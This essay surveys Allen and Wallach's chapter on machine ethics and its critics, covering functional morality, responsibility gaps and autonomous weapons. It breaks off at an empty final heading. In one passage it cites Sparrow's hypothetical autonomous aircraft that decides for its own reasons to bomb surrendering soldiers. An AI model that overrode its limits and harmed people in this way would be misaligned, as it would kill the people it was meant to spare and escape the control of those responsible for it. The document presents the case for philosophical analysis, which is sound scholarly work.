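# Allen and Wallach's "Moral Machines: Contradiction in Terms or Abdication of Human Responsibility?"

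## The chapter, the book behind it and what the authors proposed

"Moral Machines: Contradiction in Terms or Abdication of Human Responsibility?" is a chapter by Colin Allen and Wendell Wallach in *Robot Ethics* (pp. 55–68), a collection of essays that MIT Press released in late 2011 with a 2012 copyright date. The chapter is about machine ethics, the study of how to make machines behave ethically, as distinct from the ethics of the people who build and use them. Allen and Wallach restate the case they made in their 2009 book on the subject, *Moral Machines: Teaching Robots Right from Wrong*, and answer the book's critics.

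Both works concern artificial moral agents (AMAs), which are robots or programs designed to take moral considerations into account when they choose what to do. Allen and Wallach think that engineers can and should build limited AMAs, because machines already make choices that can hurt people, often in circumstances nobody planned for. Some philosophers reply that a machine cannot be moral at all. Others worry that people who call a machine a moral agent will stop holding its makers to account.

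Allen is a philosopher of science and of mind who was at Indiana University when the chapter appeared. He had worked mostly on animal cognition before he took up machines. Wallach is an ethicist at Yale University's Interdisciplinary Center for Bioethics who had earlier founded and run two computer consulting companies.

### From a journal article to the chapter

In the interview *Morality and Artificial Intelligence*, Allen (2010) recalled that the project began when an AI journal asked him for an article. A leading AI researcher had listed topics on which philosophers could help, including how to make a machine behave ethically. Allen was not an ethicist, so he recruited a colleague who was, Gary Varner, and they asked whether a computer could work out what Kant's or Bentham's theory requires. Allen, Varner and Jason Zinser published a paper on artificial moral agents in 2000. In *Any Progress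 in Building Moral Machines*, a later Carnegie Council conversation with Allen, Wallach traced the book to a series of articles that the two wrote together and with colleagues. *Why Machine Ethics?*, a short article that Allen, Wallach and Smit (2006) wrote for a computing magazine, already contains much of the book's argument.

The philosopher Peter Danielson, who reviewed the book for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, identified its three questions: whether the world needs AMAs, whether people want computers making moral decisions, and how engineers and philosophers should design them. Most of the book is about design. The authors distinguish top-down methods, which start from stated principles, bottom-up methods, which rely on learning or evolution, and hybrids of the two. They ask only in the last chapter whether robots could themselves be liable for damage or deserve rights. When Wallach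 (2010) presented the book to a colloquium, he read out the authors' view that both questions are futuristic compared with the book's aims.

The 2012 chapter gives the critics more space. It opens the second part of *Robot Ethics*, before essays by James Hughes on a Buddhist approach to machine morality and by Selmer Bringsjord and Joshua Taylor on a logic of divine commands. Patrick Lin, one of the volume's three editors, wrote in *Robot ethics book released by MIT Press* that this part is about programming ethics into a robot, which he called "an intuitive approach to controlling its behavior".

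Lin, Abney and Bekey (2012), in *Robot Ethics*, list five headings for the chapter. The first is "Toward Artificial Moral Agents", and by the second page Allen and Wallach link a machine's freedom to its need for moral standards. The next is "Philosophers, Engineers, and the Design of Artificial Moral Agents". Allen had said in the 2010 interview that engineers prefer well-defined problems while philosophers like controversial ones, and that bringing the two cultures together is hard work. Allen and Wallach cannot have had much to survey under "Early Research on the Development of AMAs, and Future Challenges", since Allen had said in the same interview that few AI projects were trying to give machines any ethical sensitivity.

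The part that has lasted longest is probably "Challenges, Objections, and Criticisms", the section before the conclusion. According to the collection's reviewers in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Allen and Wallach sort the criticisms of their book into kinds and respond to them in turn. The reviewers found the replies "refreshingly honest and constructive". Allen and Wallach concede one criticism, that the book neglects the settings in which robots operate.

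### Two dimensions, three levels

Allen and Wallach rate machines on two scales. One is autonomy, in the engineer's sense of operating without direct human oversight. A robot vacuum cleaner can be highly autonomous in this sense without having any autonomy in Kant's much stronger sense, the capacity to govern oneself by reasons. The other scale is sensitivity to moral considerations, which is how far a machine can detect the morally relevant features of a situation and let them affect what it does. A machine can score high on either scale and low on the other.

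Allen and Wallach mark out three levels on these scales. Operational morality consists of safeguards that designers fix in advance, with no moral assessment by the machine. It suits machines that work in closed environments with few options, because, as Allen explained, the designers may be able to anticipate each situation and specify the preferred action. Functional morality is a machine's own capacity to assess and respond to moral considerations. It becomes necessary in more open environments, where the machine has to identify the ethically relevant features itself and choose accordingly. Saying that a machine has functional morality does not imply that it is conscious or that anyone could sensibly blame it. Full moral agency is the status of a normal adult human, who acts on reasons that he or she understands and whom others can blame. Allen added that he and Wallach did not intend hard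 and fast distinctions between the levels.

An aircraft autopilot, for example, ranks fairly high on Allen and Wallach's scale of autonomy, since it can fly the plane for long stretches with little supervision, but close to zero on moral sensitivity. If a passenger has a heart attack, the autopilot holds its course, because nothing in its inputs could make the emergency a reason to divert. Its morality is operational, in that its designers decided what counts as a safe altitude or an acceptable turn. The philosopher James Moor, in a classification summarised by Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues (2020) in *Implementations in Machine Ethics*, used autopilots as an example of an "implicit" ethical agent, whose design reflects a concern for safety but whose software contains no ethics as such.

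An ethics advice program is the opposite case, with some ethical sensitivity but very low autonomy. The book's example is Susan and Michael Anderson's work on medical ethics. Allen (2011), in *The Future of Moral Machines*, an online forum, explained that their computer uses human judgements about medical dilemmas to infer how ethical experts weigh conflicting duties. Ethical considerations therefore enter directly into the result, unlike in an autopilot, but a person reads the advice and decides whether to act on it. The program's sensitivity is also limited because it can weigh only what someone has already encoded, and Allen complained of a "rather thin representation of the dilemmas."

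A robot with functional morality would need to act unsupervised and have some of the adviser's moral sensitivity. In 2010, Allen worried that development was lopsided. Machines were moving into more open environments, with more options and less oversight, while hardly anyone was working on their moral sensitivity.

Allen told the forum that he and Wallach used the term "AMA" both for systems with functional morality and for full human equivalents, which he thought very distant and perhaps unachievable. A critic who takes "agent" to mean the human equivalent will find the whole project absurd, but Allen and Wallach are mostly talking about systems with functional morality. They defend the term by pointing to the word "artificial". Artificial sweeteners are not sugar, as Allen put it in the 2010 interview, and the word is there to keep people aware of their own part in shaping these systems.

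### The case for functional morality

According to the reviewers in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Allen and Wallach argue in the chapter that functional morality is both possible and required, because robots will need considerable autonomy to carry out complex tasks in everyday surroundings. Their other writings explain why this autonomy would require functional morality, as does a section of Lin, Abney and Bekey's 2008 report *Autonomous Military Robotics* that credits Wallach and Allen. The argument below combines these sources.

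1. Machines already choose, without direct human oversight, among options that can harm people.
2. Designers cannot foresee every situation in which a machine will have to choose.
3. People often cannot step in soon enough to correct a bad choice.
4. Where foresight and intervention both fail, the amount of harm depends on what the machine itself can detect and take into account.
5. So machines that work in such conditions need some sensitivity to moral considerations built into them.

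The first premise was easy to support even then. Allen's examples in the 2010 interview included computers that approve credit card transactions, computers that allocate hospital resources and automatic sentries on national borders. Allen and colleagues gave a more everyday example. Allen drove from Texas to California without using a particular card until he was almost at the Pacific. When he tried to buy fuel with it, the card company's computer refused the transaction because it had no trail of purchases to explain the distance. The authors admit that the stakes were tiny, and they ask the reader to imagine an automated medical system refusing a life-saving operation. But Allen telephoned the company, and a person listened to him and lifted the block. The case therefore illustrates the first premise but is, if anything, a small counterexample to the third.

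Lin and colleagues give three reasons for the second premise. First, robots are becoming more autonomous. Second, they will meet influences that their designers did not anticipate, because the environment is complex or because someone uses them for a purpose they were not built for. Third, the technology is so complicated that engineers cannot predict how a robot will respond to new inputs. Allen, Wallach and Smit attribute this last difficulty to the way modern systems are built, with hundreds of engineers in different companies and teams working on separate components, so that sometimes no single person or group fully understands how the whole system will respond.

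The book's example for the third premise is the US power blackout of 2003, when software agents and control systems at the power plants set off shutdown procedures, "leaving almost no time for human intervention". Danielson found this a surprising choice, since a power network is very different from a service robot. The authors use their own term, "(ro)bots", to cover both physical robots and software agents. Danielson objected that such a broad term makes the urgency of one kind of machine seem to apply to another. A program that searches the web for personal data doesn't have to react within moments, as a power grid does, so the company running it has no excuse for leaving out human supervision.

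He is right about that, and the blackout is also limited as evidence in another way. It clearly shows that automated systems can outpace the people in charge of them, which supports the third premise. But it does not support the fourth, because it does not show that moral sensitivity in the control software would have helped. Perhaps a system able to weigh the harm to people who lost power would have shut down fewer plants, or perhaps the grid needed better ordinary engineering.

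For the fourth, Allen and colleagues compare autonomous systems to a toaster. Nobody blames a toaster that catches fire, though its designers may be at fault. An autonomous system that causes harm unknowingly may be equally blameless, but people still get hurt. To limit harm in situations its designers never considered, the system has to recognize possible harms and take them into account when it chooses what to do. This is what Allen and colleagues mean when they ask for more than traditional product safety.

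On page 56 of the chapter, Allen and Wallach quote Rosalind Picard, the director of the Affective Computing Group at MIT, who wrote in her 1997 book *Affective Computing* that "The greater the freedom of a machine, the more it will need moral standards". The sentence fits their two scales, with freedom as autonomy and standards as sensitivity. It became something of a motto for them and appears again in the lecture slides *Engineering for Responsibility* (Wallach 2013). But a machine with more freedom might only need stricter limits, which its designers could set in advance, and that would still be operational morality. The argument also needs the second premise, the failure of foresight, to show that the machine itself must apply moral standards.

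The conclusion also applies only to machines that people have decided to use in such conditions. Someone could accept the first four steps and infer that the machines should not be used there. In 2006 the authors thought autonomous systems were coming "whether we like it or not", but they accepted that if building or managing AMAs proved to have clear limits, people should intervene more in the decisions of computers and robots. In the book they claim that automated systems that use moral criteria to rank their options are preferable, all things considered, to systems that ignore moral issues. That is a low bar, because the comparison is with another machine rather than with a person doing the job.

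### The two charges in the title

"Contradiction in terms" is the charge that no machine could be moral, so that the phrase "moral machine" describes nothing. Allen reported that many of his colleagues took the idea as a kind of joke. They told him that machines do only what people tell them to do, whereas morality is an issue only for creatures that can choose to do wrong. In other versions of the charge, machines cannot be moral because they lack consciousness or real understanding. All these versions share the idea that full moral agency is the only kind, and that functional morality is therefore a misnomer.

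In the 2010 interview, Allen attributed the charge of "abdication of human responsibility" to those who say that calling machines "agents" helps people disown the consequences of their own technologies. The feared result is a responsibility gap, in which a machine causes harm for which no person can fairly be held responsible. A related complaint is that Allen and Wallach focused too much on the machine and too little on the sociotechnical system, meaning the machines together with the people, roles and institutions that design, use and oversee them. A passage on Allen and Wallach's blog, *Colin Allen on Moral Machines in the NYTimes* (2012), raises the broader question of whether talk of artificial moral agents contributes to dehumanisation, reduces human autonomy and lowers the barriers to war.

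A critic can make both of the title's charges at once, even though the title joins them with "or". Someone who believes that machines cannot be moral has more reason to object when people talk as if they could, because responsibility passed to something that cannot bear it disappears. Answering one charge also doesn't settle the other. If Allen and Wallach can show that "moral machine" makes sense in the functional meaning, the worry about blame remains. It may even be worse, because a machine with some moral capacity is a more believable scapegoat than a machine with none.

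## Is a moral machine a contradiction in terms?

The claim that "moral machine" is a literal contradiction, like "married bachelor," is hard to defend. If human beings are physical systems, then at least one kind of machine is already moral. Even John Searle, whose "Chinese room" is the most famous argument that computers understand nothing, wrote in 1980 that people are thinking machines, and the thesis *Artificial Moral Agency* opens with that passage. The narrower objection worth answering is that moral agency requires capacities that computers running programs lack, and that calling such a computer "moral" therefore misuses the word.

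The capacities critics usually name are consciousness, intention, free will and an understanding of reasons. Kant's example of an honest shopkeeper shows why they might matter. The shopkeeper charges everyone the same fair price, but only because cheating would be bad for business. He does what duty requires, but Kant gives him no moral credit because duty isn't his motive. A computer that charges a fair price seems to have an even weaker claim to credit. It doesn't know what fairness is, it doesn't mean to be fair, it could not have decided to cheat, and nothing matters to it. Some of Allen's colleagues added that people are good only insofar as they overcome an urge to do wrong, and a machine has no such urges.

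That last addition is the weakest part of the case, and the rest of the objection doesn't depend on it. Allen pointed out in 2010 that the addition assumes a human psychology, in which selfish inclinations conflict with duty, and that artificial agents may not have one. Moor, in *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*, asked why robots couldn't be "more like angels than we are".

### The authors' reply

In the Carnegie Council conversation, Allen recalled that the chapter addresses "half a dozen or so" criticisms, and that he and Wallach said in the chapter that their book had already dealt with all of them in some way except the one they concede. So their answer about what machines are is essentially the book's. In calling machines functionally moral, they do not claim that the machines have any of the disputed capacities. In pages of the book that Allen posted to his forum, he and Wallach write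 that "it doesn't really matter" whether artificial systems are genuine moral agents, because engineers have the same objective either way, to make advanced machines act as much like moral agents as possible. Allen's example in 2010 was military research into whether autonomous robots could follow the Geneva conventions. He thought the question was pressing whether or not the robots were conscious.

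They answer the complaint about "autonomy" in the same way. Allen told the Carnegie Council that philosophers in the Kantian tradition disliked the word. He and Wallach agreed that machines had no autonomy in Kant's sense, and used the word to mean only a lack of supervision. Allen said that an adult can't look away from a small child for long without risking something bad, yet many machines act with nobody watching them that closely.

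This adequately defends the word "autonomy", since engineers already used it in the weaker sense and the danger Allen describes is real under any name. But the Kantians have a point about Allen and Wallach's diagram, which puts full moral agency at the far end of two scales, autonomy and moral sensitivity. This suggests that a machine moves towards full moral agency by operating with less oversight, though even a year of running unattended would bring it no closer to Kantian autonomy.

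### Does the reply change the subject?

Allen and Wallach's appeal to functional morality partly changes the question, because it doesn't address whether a machine could be a moral agent in the way a person is. They are entitled to change it, and doing so removes the contradiction. A machine can detect that an action would hurt someone, and choose differently as a result, without anyone having to say that it is conscious. But this reply works only if engineers can build this limited capacity without the fuller ones.

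The philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh doubted this on Allen's forum. Sensitivity to the ethically relevant features of a situation sounded to him like human moral judgement, which many philosophers think requires self-consciousness and which seems to involve emotion. He also worried that a robot that appears moral will deceive people into trusting it too much. Allen answered that people already let machines with much less moral capacity operate without a human in the loop, and that he didn't expect the deception to cause as much trouble as Coeckelbergh imagined. He had been more concerned in the 2010 interview, where he warned that when a robot responds to a person's sad face by looking sad, the person may credit it with empathy it does not have. He also hoped that the odd phrase "artificial moral agent" would make users cautious, but a phrase in a philosophy book is unlikely to have much effect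 on someone looking at that robot's face.

Jonathan Dancy, a philosopher who thinks that moral judgement does not consist in applying general principles, told Allen that people need a machine to select the most appropriate option in each situation, but that it need not have the concept of appropriateness. Nor does it need to feel the regret that a virtuous person feels when a duty has to give way to a greater one. Dancy still thought the selection very demanding, because slight differences between situations can change what is right, and no rules settle how. Juries, for example, decide case by case whether conduct was negligent, without general criteria of negligence.

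Allen replied with an analogy to the board game Go. The best programs of 2011 played like strong amateurs, and he called it an open question whether existing AI methods could match the subtle judgement of the best human players. In 2016, AlphaGo beat the master Lee Sedol. That supports Allen's analogy, since a program without any apparent inner life matched a kind of judgement that experts found hard to put into rules. But AlphaGo could learn from many games which moves tended to win because Go has a final score, and a machine judging negligence has no such score.

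Other defenders dispute the list of required capacities. John Sullins, a philosopher who had argued since 2006 that some robots are moral agents, told the forum that full autonomy, free will and consciousness are all philosophically suspect conditions. He argued that humans may not meet them, and that if they are necessary, humans may not be moral agents either, which is absurd. Allen agreed that free will and Kantian autonomy may not be conditions of human moral agency. He was more careful about consciousness. Some elements of it seemed undeniable to him, but he thought "qualia", the felt qualities of experience, were too contentious to serve as a test. He was right to be careful, because Sullins's argument is much stronger against free will than against consciousness. Philosophers seriously dispute whether people have free will, but few dispute that people are conscious. A defender who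 wants to drop consciousness from the list must therefore show that moral agency does not depend on it. According to *Artificial Persons* (2026), Semler argued in 2024 that the core capacities for moral agency can exist without phenomenal consciousness.

Sparrow (2021), in *Why machines cannot be moral*, raises an objection that would remain even if machines had every capacity on the list. Drawing on the philosopher Raimond Gaita, he argues that an ethical dilemma is a problem for a particular person, not for just anyone in a similar situation. Suppose two people are each deciding whether to give up a career to care for a parent. They might rightly decide differently, and neither could hand the decision to somebody else and still have made it. If Sparrow is right, a machine that produces the answer a wise person would give has not done what the wise person did. This seems true of some dilemmas,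 but most of the cases that worry Allen and Wallach, such as whether an automated system should refuse a patient life-saving treatment, are not questions about how the system should live.

### Moor's four kinds and "mindless morality"

Moor also defends machine ethics without claiming that machines are persons. He distinguishes four kinds of ethical agent:

- Ethical impact agents are machines whose actions have ethical consequences, intended or not. Moor's examples include robotic camel jockeys in Qatar, which reduce the exploitation of children as riders.
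- Implicit ethical agents have ethical considerations built into their design. A cash machine that checks the customer's balance and limits withdrawals is one.
- Explicit ethical agents identify and process ethical information about a variety of situations, and can work out a reasonable resolution when principles conflict.
- Full ethical agents do this too, and also have consciousness, intentionality and free will. Normal adult humans are the main example.

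Moor recommends that researchers aim for explicit agents, which would be sophisticated enough to be useful but "not so sophisticated that they might never exist".

Moor's implicit agents correspond roughly to Allen and Wallach's operational morality, and his explicit agents to functional morality. The match is imperfect because Moor does not rank machines by how closely people supervise them. A medical ethics adviser could be an explicit agent in his scheme even if a doctor made every decision. Moor also goes further than Allen and Wallach need to, because he thinks explicit agents act from ethics and not merely according to it. Kant denied that the shopkeeper acts this way.

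Moor's main argument is a comparison with chess. A chess program lacks consciousness and free will but plays well, because it receives adequate information about the game and processes it well. He sees no reason why ethics should be different. The comparison is convincing about actions. Whether a chess move is good doesn't depend on who makes it, and the same is true of a decision to send food to the people who need it most. But people also use moral words to judge agents, and they care whether someone helped out of kindness or for show, whereas a player's motives don't affect the result of a chess game.

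In 2004, Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders had gone further than Moor by defending a "mindless morality" in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*. They count something as an agent if it responds to its surroundings, can change its own state without an outside stimulus, and can change the rules by which it does so. It is a moral agent if its actions can cause moral good or evil. Such an agent can be accountable, in that it is the source of a harm and people may correct, disconnect or delete it, but it is not responsible, because responsibility requires intentions and other mental states. A contributor to Allen's forum, whom Allen addressed as Ugo, made the same distinction, arguing that a robot soldier that uses disproportionate force does something bad and an underwater vehicle that repairs an oil rig does something good, but that praising or blaming either would be meaningless.

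This avoids the argument about minds, but it requires very little of a moral agent. Floridi and Sanders would count a trading program that learned from experience and wiped out people's pensions as a moral agent, even if it had no information about pensions or harm. Allen and Wallach would say that the problem with it was its lack of functional morality. "Accountable" also normally describes someone who can be asked to explain themselves, so Floridi and Sanders are still stretching the ordinary meaning of a word.

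### Beavers on ethical nihilism

Anthony Beavers thinks this stretching of words is dangerous. In *Moral machines and the threat of ethical nihilism* (2011), a chapter in the same volume, he takes the history of the word "thinking" as a warning. Alan Turing predicted in 1950 that by the end of the century people would speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted. Beavers reports Ray Kurzweil's view that the prediction came true, although no machine had passed Turing's test. Researchers had come to treat thinking as computation, which made it something computers could do. The word no longer covered thoughtfulness, insight or wisdom. Beavers says his phone is smart, but he does not consider it thoughtful or wise.

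Beavers expects the same to happen to "moral". Engineers need a morality they can implement, and traditional theories such as Kant's and utilitarianism are hard to implement, partly because a machine cannot easily identify which of countless facts are morally relevant. Engineers therefore turn to hybrid designs and models based on virtue, and judge the results by behaviour. In 2000, Allen, Varner and Zinser discussed a Moral Turing Test, which would judge a machine by whether its moral performance could be distinguished from a person's. If passing is enough, conscience and intention may be one way of being a moral agent, but they are no longer necessary. Beavers concludes that Moor's distinction between explicit and full agents then disappears, and that being responsible for something comes to mean only having caused it. He calls this outcome nihilism because it removes the internal sanctions,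 such as a guilty conscience, that make people care whether they act well.

Allen and Wallach have a fairly good reply, since they maintain the distinction between functional morality and full moral agency that Beavers expects to disappear. Beavers's own example also weakens his argument somewhat. After decades of smart devices, he could still say that his phone was smart but not wise and expect readers to agree.

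But Beavers is predicting what happens to a word once many people use it, and careful definitions in one book can't prevent that. The book's statement that genuine moral agency "doesn't really matter" for engineering is also the sort of remark he fears, at least if readers forget the qualification. So far, specialists seem to have kept the meanings apart. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes moral agency, the capacity to act for moral reasons and bear responsibility, from moral competence, and warns that people's favourable judgements of a model's answers do not show that the model has moral understanding. The warning is still necessary, which slightly supports Beavers's prediction.

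### How would a machine grow up?

In *Moral Machines?*, an essay in *Science and Engineering Ethics*, Pritchard (2012) notes that people take great care over how children develop morally because they entrust moral agents with serious responsibilities. They hope that children will eventually become full moral agents. Allen and Wallach talk of making incremental progress towards artificial moral agents, even if nobody ever builds a complete one. Pritchard asks what moral development would be for a machine that is only part of the way there, and whether it would include anything like moral education.

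Part of Pritchard's essay argues against a stronger claim than Allen and Wallach make. He describes artificial moral agents as machines that can themselves be held morally accountable, which functional morality does not require. But the question is still a good one without that description. A child's mistakes are tolerable partly because adults keep the child away from decisions that are too difficult, and give the child more responsibility as their judgement improves. Allen's comparison with an unsupervised child supports Pritchard's point, because companies put machines to work without increasing their responsibility gradually.

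Dancy suggested on the forum that connectionist machines, meaning networks that learn from examples, might learn from past cases under guidance, much as children do. Engineers might then copy the result into another machine, whereas each human has to learn separately. Allen replied that the book discusses this affinity approvingly. In the 2010 interview he also drew on his work on animals, some of which build something like trust by playing and by exchanging food and grooming. He said that, as far as anyone knows, these animals don't deliberate reflectively, but that not all human decency comes from explicit ethical reasoning either.

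These remarks suggest that a machine could learn decent behaviour without ever becoming a full moral agent. They don't explain how it would come to care about behaving well or to question what its teachers taught it, both of which a parent would want from a child. Copying one machine's good judgement to thousands of others also poses a practical difficulty, because engineers could copy its mistakes just as easily.

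### The disagreement left out of the book

Allen and Wallach disagree about whether a machine could ever achieve full moral agency. Wallach told the Carnegie Council that hiding this disagreement was perhaps one of the book's greatest failings. They had written only what both could accept. Allen recalled that the text says in one or two places that they may not completely agree but can go ahead anyway, and several readers had told him they wished the book had included the argument.

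Wallach described Allen as a functionalist, someone who identifies mental states by what they do in a system and not by what the system is made of. A functionalist has no reason in principle to deny full moral agency to a machine with the right organisation. Wallach himself doubted that people could give computers some of the higher-order capabilities that go into refined moral decision-making. Allen accepted the functionalist label, with qualifications. He did not expect a quick solution, and admitted that nobody understood these capabilities well enough to build them. But he was "more deflationary" about what they are, by which he seems to have meant that they may be less mysterious than Wallach supposes. In 2010 he had said he would be very surprised if his grandchildren or great-grandchildren were not surrounded by robots able to do anything a person can, physically or cognitively.

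Allen and Wallach's disagreement makes little difference to whether a hospital computer should take harm into account, which is presumably why they could write the book together, but it matters a good deal for the objection. If Allen is right, functional morality may be an early stage of real morality, and the critics are wrong about machines as such. If Wallach is right, functional morality is a permanent substitute, and the critics are right about full moral agency, though machines can be useful without it.

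### Language models and the old premises

Philosophers have recently applied the same arguments to large language models, the systems behind chatbots and many AI agents. Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, defends the premise that machines lack the necessary capacities. A language model calculates probabilities for what comes next in a text, and a sampling step picks one possibility, so the same question can receive different answers. Keshet argues that this variation is not choice. He holds that responsibility requires an agent that makes commitments and recognises its actions as its own, and that a model does neither. He also argues that a model's words are about things only in a derived sense, and that agency requires intrinsic intentionality. He rejects the functionalist reply that the right organisation would be enough.

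Keshet is surely right that randomness is not free will. His claim that a probabilistic mapping from inputs to outputs fully characterises a model is less decisive, because a physicist might one day fully characterise a human brain without mentioning reasons, and people would still act for reasons. Moor, following Daniel Dennett, similarly argues that we can describe a computer as a physical object, a design or a system with beliefs and goals without these descriptions conflicting. Keshet therefore needs a further argument that the lower-level description of a model rules out the higher-level one. He also accepts that people can evaluate a model's outputs by moral and other norms, which is most of what functional morality requires.

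Martela (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and free will*, disputes the premise that machines lack free will. Drawing on Dennett and Christian List, he holds that free will requires intentional agency, genuine alternatives and control over one's actions. He argues that agents that combine a language model with memory, planning and the means to carry out plans have all three in a functional sense. List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, proposes a pragmatic test based on whether people have good explanatory reasons to see a system as an intentional agent that chooses between alternatives and controls what it does.

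A critic like Keshet will say that "functional free will" changes the subject, as "functional morality" did. But even on Martela's account, free will does not make a machine good. Aalto University's *AI meets the conditions for having free will*, which reports his study, adds in its headline that people need to give AI "a moral compass". An agent with functional free will but no moral compass would be high on Allen and Wallach's scale of autonomy and low on their scale of moral sensitivity, the combination that worried them.

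## Do moral machines let people off their responsibility?

If a hospital's software wrongly refuses a patient an operation, the staff may say that the computer made the decision. Critics of Allen and Wallach fear that the phrase "artificial moral agent" will make this excuse more believable. People could use the excuse to shift the blame after a harm, or beforehand to justify doing whatever the machine recommends.

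People were blaming computers before Allen and Wallach's book. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* lists several reasons why. The computer is often the immediate cause of the harm, while the people who built it are far away. Users readily attribute intentions to it, especially when its designers have made it interact like a person. It also does work that a human used to be responsible for. In 1989 the philosopher John Ladd described the resulting illusion that people have "abdicated" their decisions to the computer. The illusion is especially strong when a system both makes and carries out decisions without human oversight. These are the systems that Allen and Wallach want to make morally sensitive. Once people have blamed the computer, they see no need to look for human mistakes.

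None of these causes depends on what philosophers call the machine, so dropping the term "artificial moral agent" would not remove the temptation. The computer scientist Batya Friedman and the psychologist Peter Kahn instead recommended designing machines that seem less like agents and that advise people rather than act for them. An AMA with functional morality would go against at least the second recommendation, because it would act for people.

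### Johnson's criticism

Deborah Johnson objected to talk of artificial moral agents in *Computer systems* (2006), three years before the book appeared. She denies that computers can be moral agents, because they lack intentions that arise from freedom. But she thinks it is more important, and often overlooked in this debate, that a computer is part of a sociotechnical system and has a use and a meaning only because of the people, practices and institutions around it. Anyone who discusses the machine by itself has to ignore these surroundings, and so loses sight of the people who designed and deployed it.

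Johnson's simplest example is a landmine that kills a child many years after a battle. Nobody is operating the mine when it explodes, and nobody intended to kill that child. Johnson still thinks it is a mistake to call the mine's behaviour autonomous, because its designers made it respond to pressure from any source and soldiers chose where to put it. She then imagines a program that plants a worm in vulnerable computers and learns as it goes, until neither its designer nor its user knows precisely how it works. She thinks this makes no difference, because the program learns as someone programmed it to learn, and people who release a program they do not fully understand are taking a risk.

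She does not conclude that machines are morally neutral. Designers build them to respond in particular ways, and a mine that explodes under any footstep makes the world worse than one that does not. She says that the designer, artifact and user act together when someone uses a machine, and that all three deserve moral scrutiny. An investigator can use this account to identify what to examine, but it is less useful when the designer and the user blame each other, because it does not specify how much responsibility each has.

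Wallach summarised her criticism of the book for the Carnegie Council as asking why we should focus on autonomy when humans often set the agenda and the roles for the machines.

### "Guilty as charged"

Allen and Wallach largely accept the criticism. They plead "guilty as charged" to having perhaps encouraged the illusion that AI's dangers have a technological fix (p. 65, quoted in a review of the collection in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews). They admit that they gave too little thought to the settings in which robots and software agents work, and to the people responsible for arranging those settings. The reviewers do not name the critic, but Allen later told the Carnegie Council that Johnson's point was the one the book had not really dealt with, and that he and Wallach had taken it more seriously than the others.

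This is a substantial concession, because the book's argument begins with machines that already make choices in conditions nobody can fully foresee, and people decide whether to put them there. A hospital worried about wrongful refusals could make its software more sensitive to patients' needs. It could also let the software approve operations but require a doctor to make every refusal, which might work better and needs no progress in machine ethics.

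Allen nevertheless said that he does not go "all the way" with Johnson. Organisations already put systems to work without anyone questioning every decision, and he thinks that technical and sociotechnical solutions have to be pursued together. He had given a related reason in 2011, when Jonathan Dancy doubted that engineers should try to build machines that follow moral principles. Allen replied that even if nobody should attempt full moral agency, he would need "a much more detailed case about the potential risks" before giving up on something more limited.

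Johnson's account is compatible with limited functional morality. If designers can make a mine that responds to any footstep, they could also make a device that detects a child and does not go off. The second device would have a little functional morality, and its designers would be as responsible for it as for the mine. Johnson would object only to calling it an independent moral agent. The disagreement over the burden of proof is harder to resolve. Allen and Wallach want critics to show that limited artificial moral agents are too risky, whereas companies that sell drugs or aircraft normally have to show that their products are safe.

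### Could nobody be responsible?

In *Technology with No Human Responsibility?* (2014), Johnson addressed a direct challenge to her view from Andreas Matthias, who had argued in 2004 that machines which change their own rules as they operate create a responsibility gap. He thought it unjust to hold the makers of such machines responsible because they cannot control or predict what the machines will do.

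In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) applies the idea to war. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons and want to surrender. The aircraft has made no targeting error, and it has reasons for the attack, perhaps that guarding prisoners would take too many resources, but they do not justify it. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge, and Sparrow asks who should be tried when the aircraft does it.

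The programmers designed the aircraft to learn from experience and make choices they could not predict. The commanding officer sent it into battle but did not control its choices, much as an officer does not control a soldier who disobeys orders. The aircraft cannot suffer punishment. If it could, it would probably be a full moral agent, and sending it to war in place of a human soldier would have no moral advantage. Sparrow concludes that armies should not use such weapons, because a just war requires that someone can be held responsible for the deaths. Otherwise, he argues, we treat our enemies like vermin. Having a human approve each attack would avoid the problem for a while, but he expects faster battles to push armies to give up that safeguard.

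Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, reply with a comparison that Sparrow also uses. Child soldiers may be too young to bear full responsibility for killing, yet Joseph Kony, whose Lord's Resistance Army abducted and armed children, is clearly responsible for what they did. Similarly, it is negligent to let a learner drive a car alone. Simpson and Müller accept that a responsibility gap can exist when young children commit a murder that their parents could not have foreseen. A military robot is different because people armed it and sent it out. This is a strong reply to Sparrow's defence of the commander if the commander knew, or should have known, that the robot might not act as ordered.

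Simpson and Müller do find a smaller gap, which concerns blame. They call the standard of reliability required of a bridge its "tolerance level". If a seven-ton truck brings down a bridge with a five-ton limit, the driver is responsible, and if the bridge falls because the builders put too much sand in the concrete, they are. But if it falls after the sort of rain that comes once in 300 years, perhaps nobody is to blame, because the money for a stronger bridge could do more good elsewhere. Similarly, perhaps nobody is to blame if a robot kills civilians even though its designers, regulators and commanders all met a justified standard. Someone might still owe compensation, as a drug company may for a rare side effect.

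The answer then depends on the standard that robots must meet. Simpson and Müller require that robots expose civilians to less risk of unjust death than an all-human force would, and that the risk be as low as technology allows. They also consider whether it is fair to spare one side's soldiers while the other side's civilians remain in danger. Suppose that 20 million people each have a 1 in 500,000 chance of dying, so 40 deaths are expected. One policy would cut the expected deaths to 11 but increase the risk to a million people fivefold, which seems unfair to those people. Another would remove the risk for half the population and halve it for the rest, leaving 10 expected deaths. The second policy benefits people unequally but makes everyone safer. Simpson and Müller think that using sufficiently reliable robots would resemble the second policy.

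The comparison assumes that the amount of fighting stays the same. A government that no longer risks its own soldiers may go to war more often, so civilians could be worse off even if each battle were safer for them and no robot malfunctioned.

Johnson replies to Matthias and Sparrow that technical complexity alone cannot create a responsibility gap. People would have to decide both to release machines that nobody can control and to accept that nobody has to answer for them. The first decision does not commit them to the second. Under strict liability, for example, the law holds people liable for some harms without proof of fault. Johnson admits that people might accept a gap, and worries that treating it as inevitable will make them more comfortable with it.

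She is right that people could choose to make someone liable. But Sparrow wants someone who deserves blame for a killing, and a person can be made to pay without being at fault. Still, his argument is weaker than it looks, because people who deploy an uncontrollable weapon are usually at fault for deploying it, whether or not the law makes them pay.

### Hew's mousetrap

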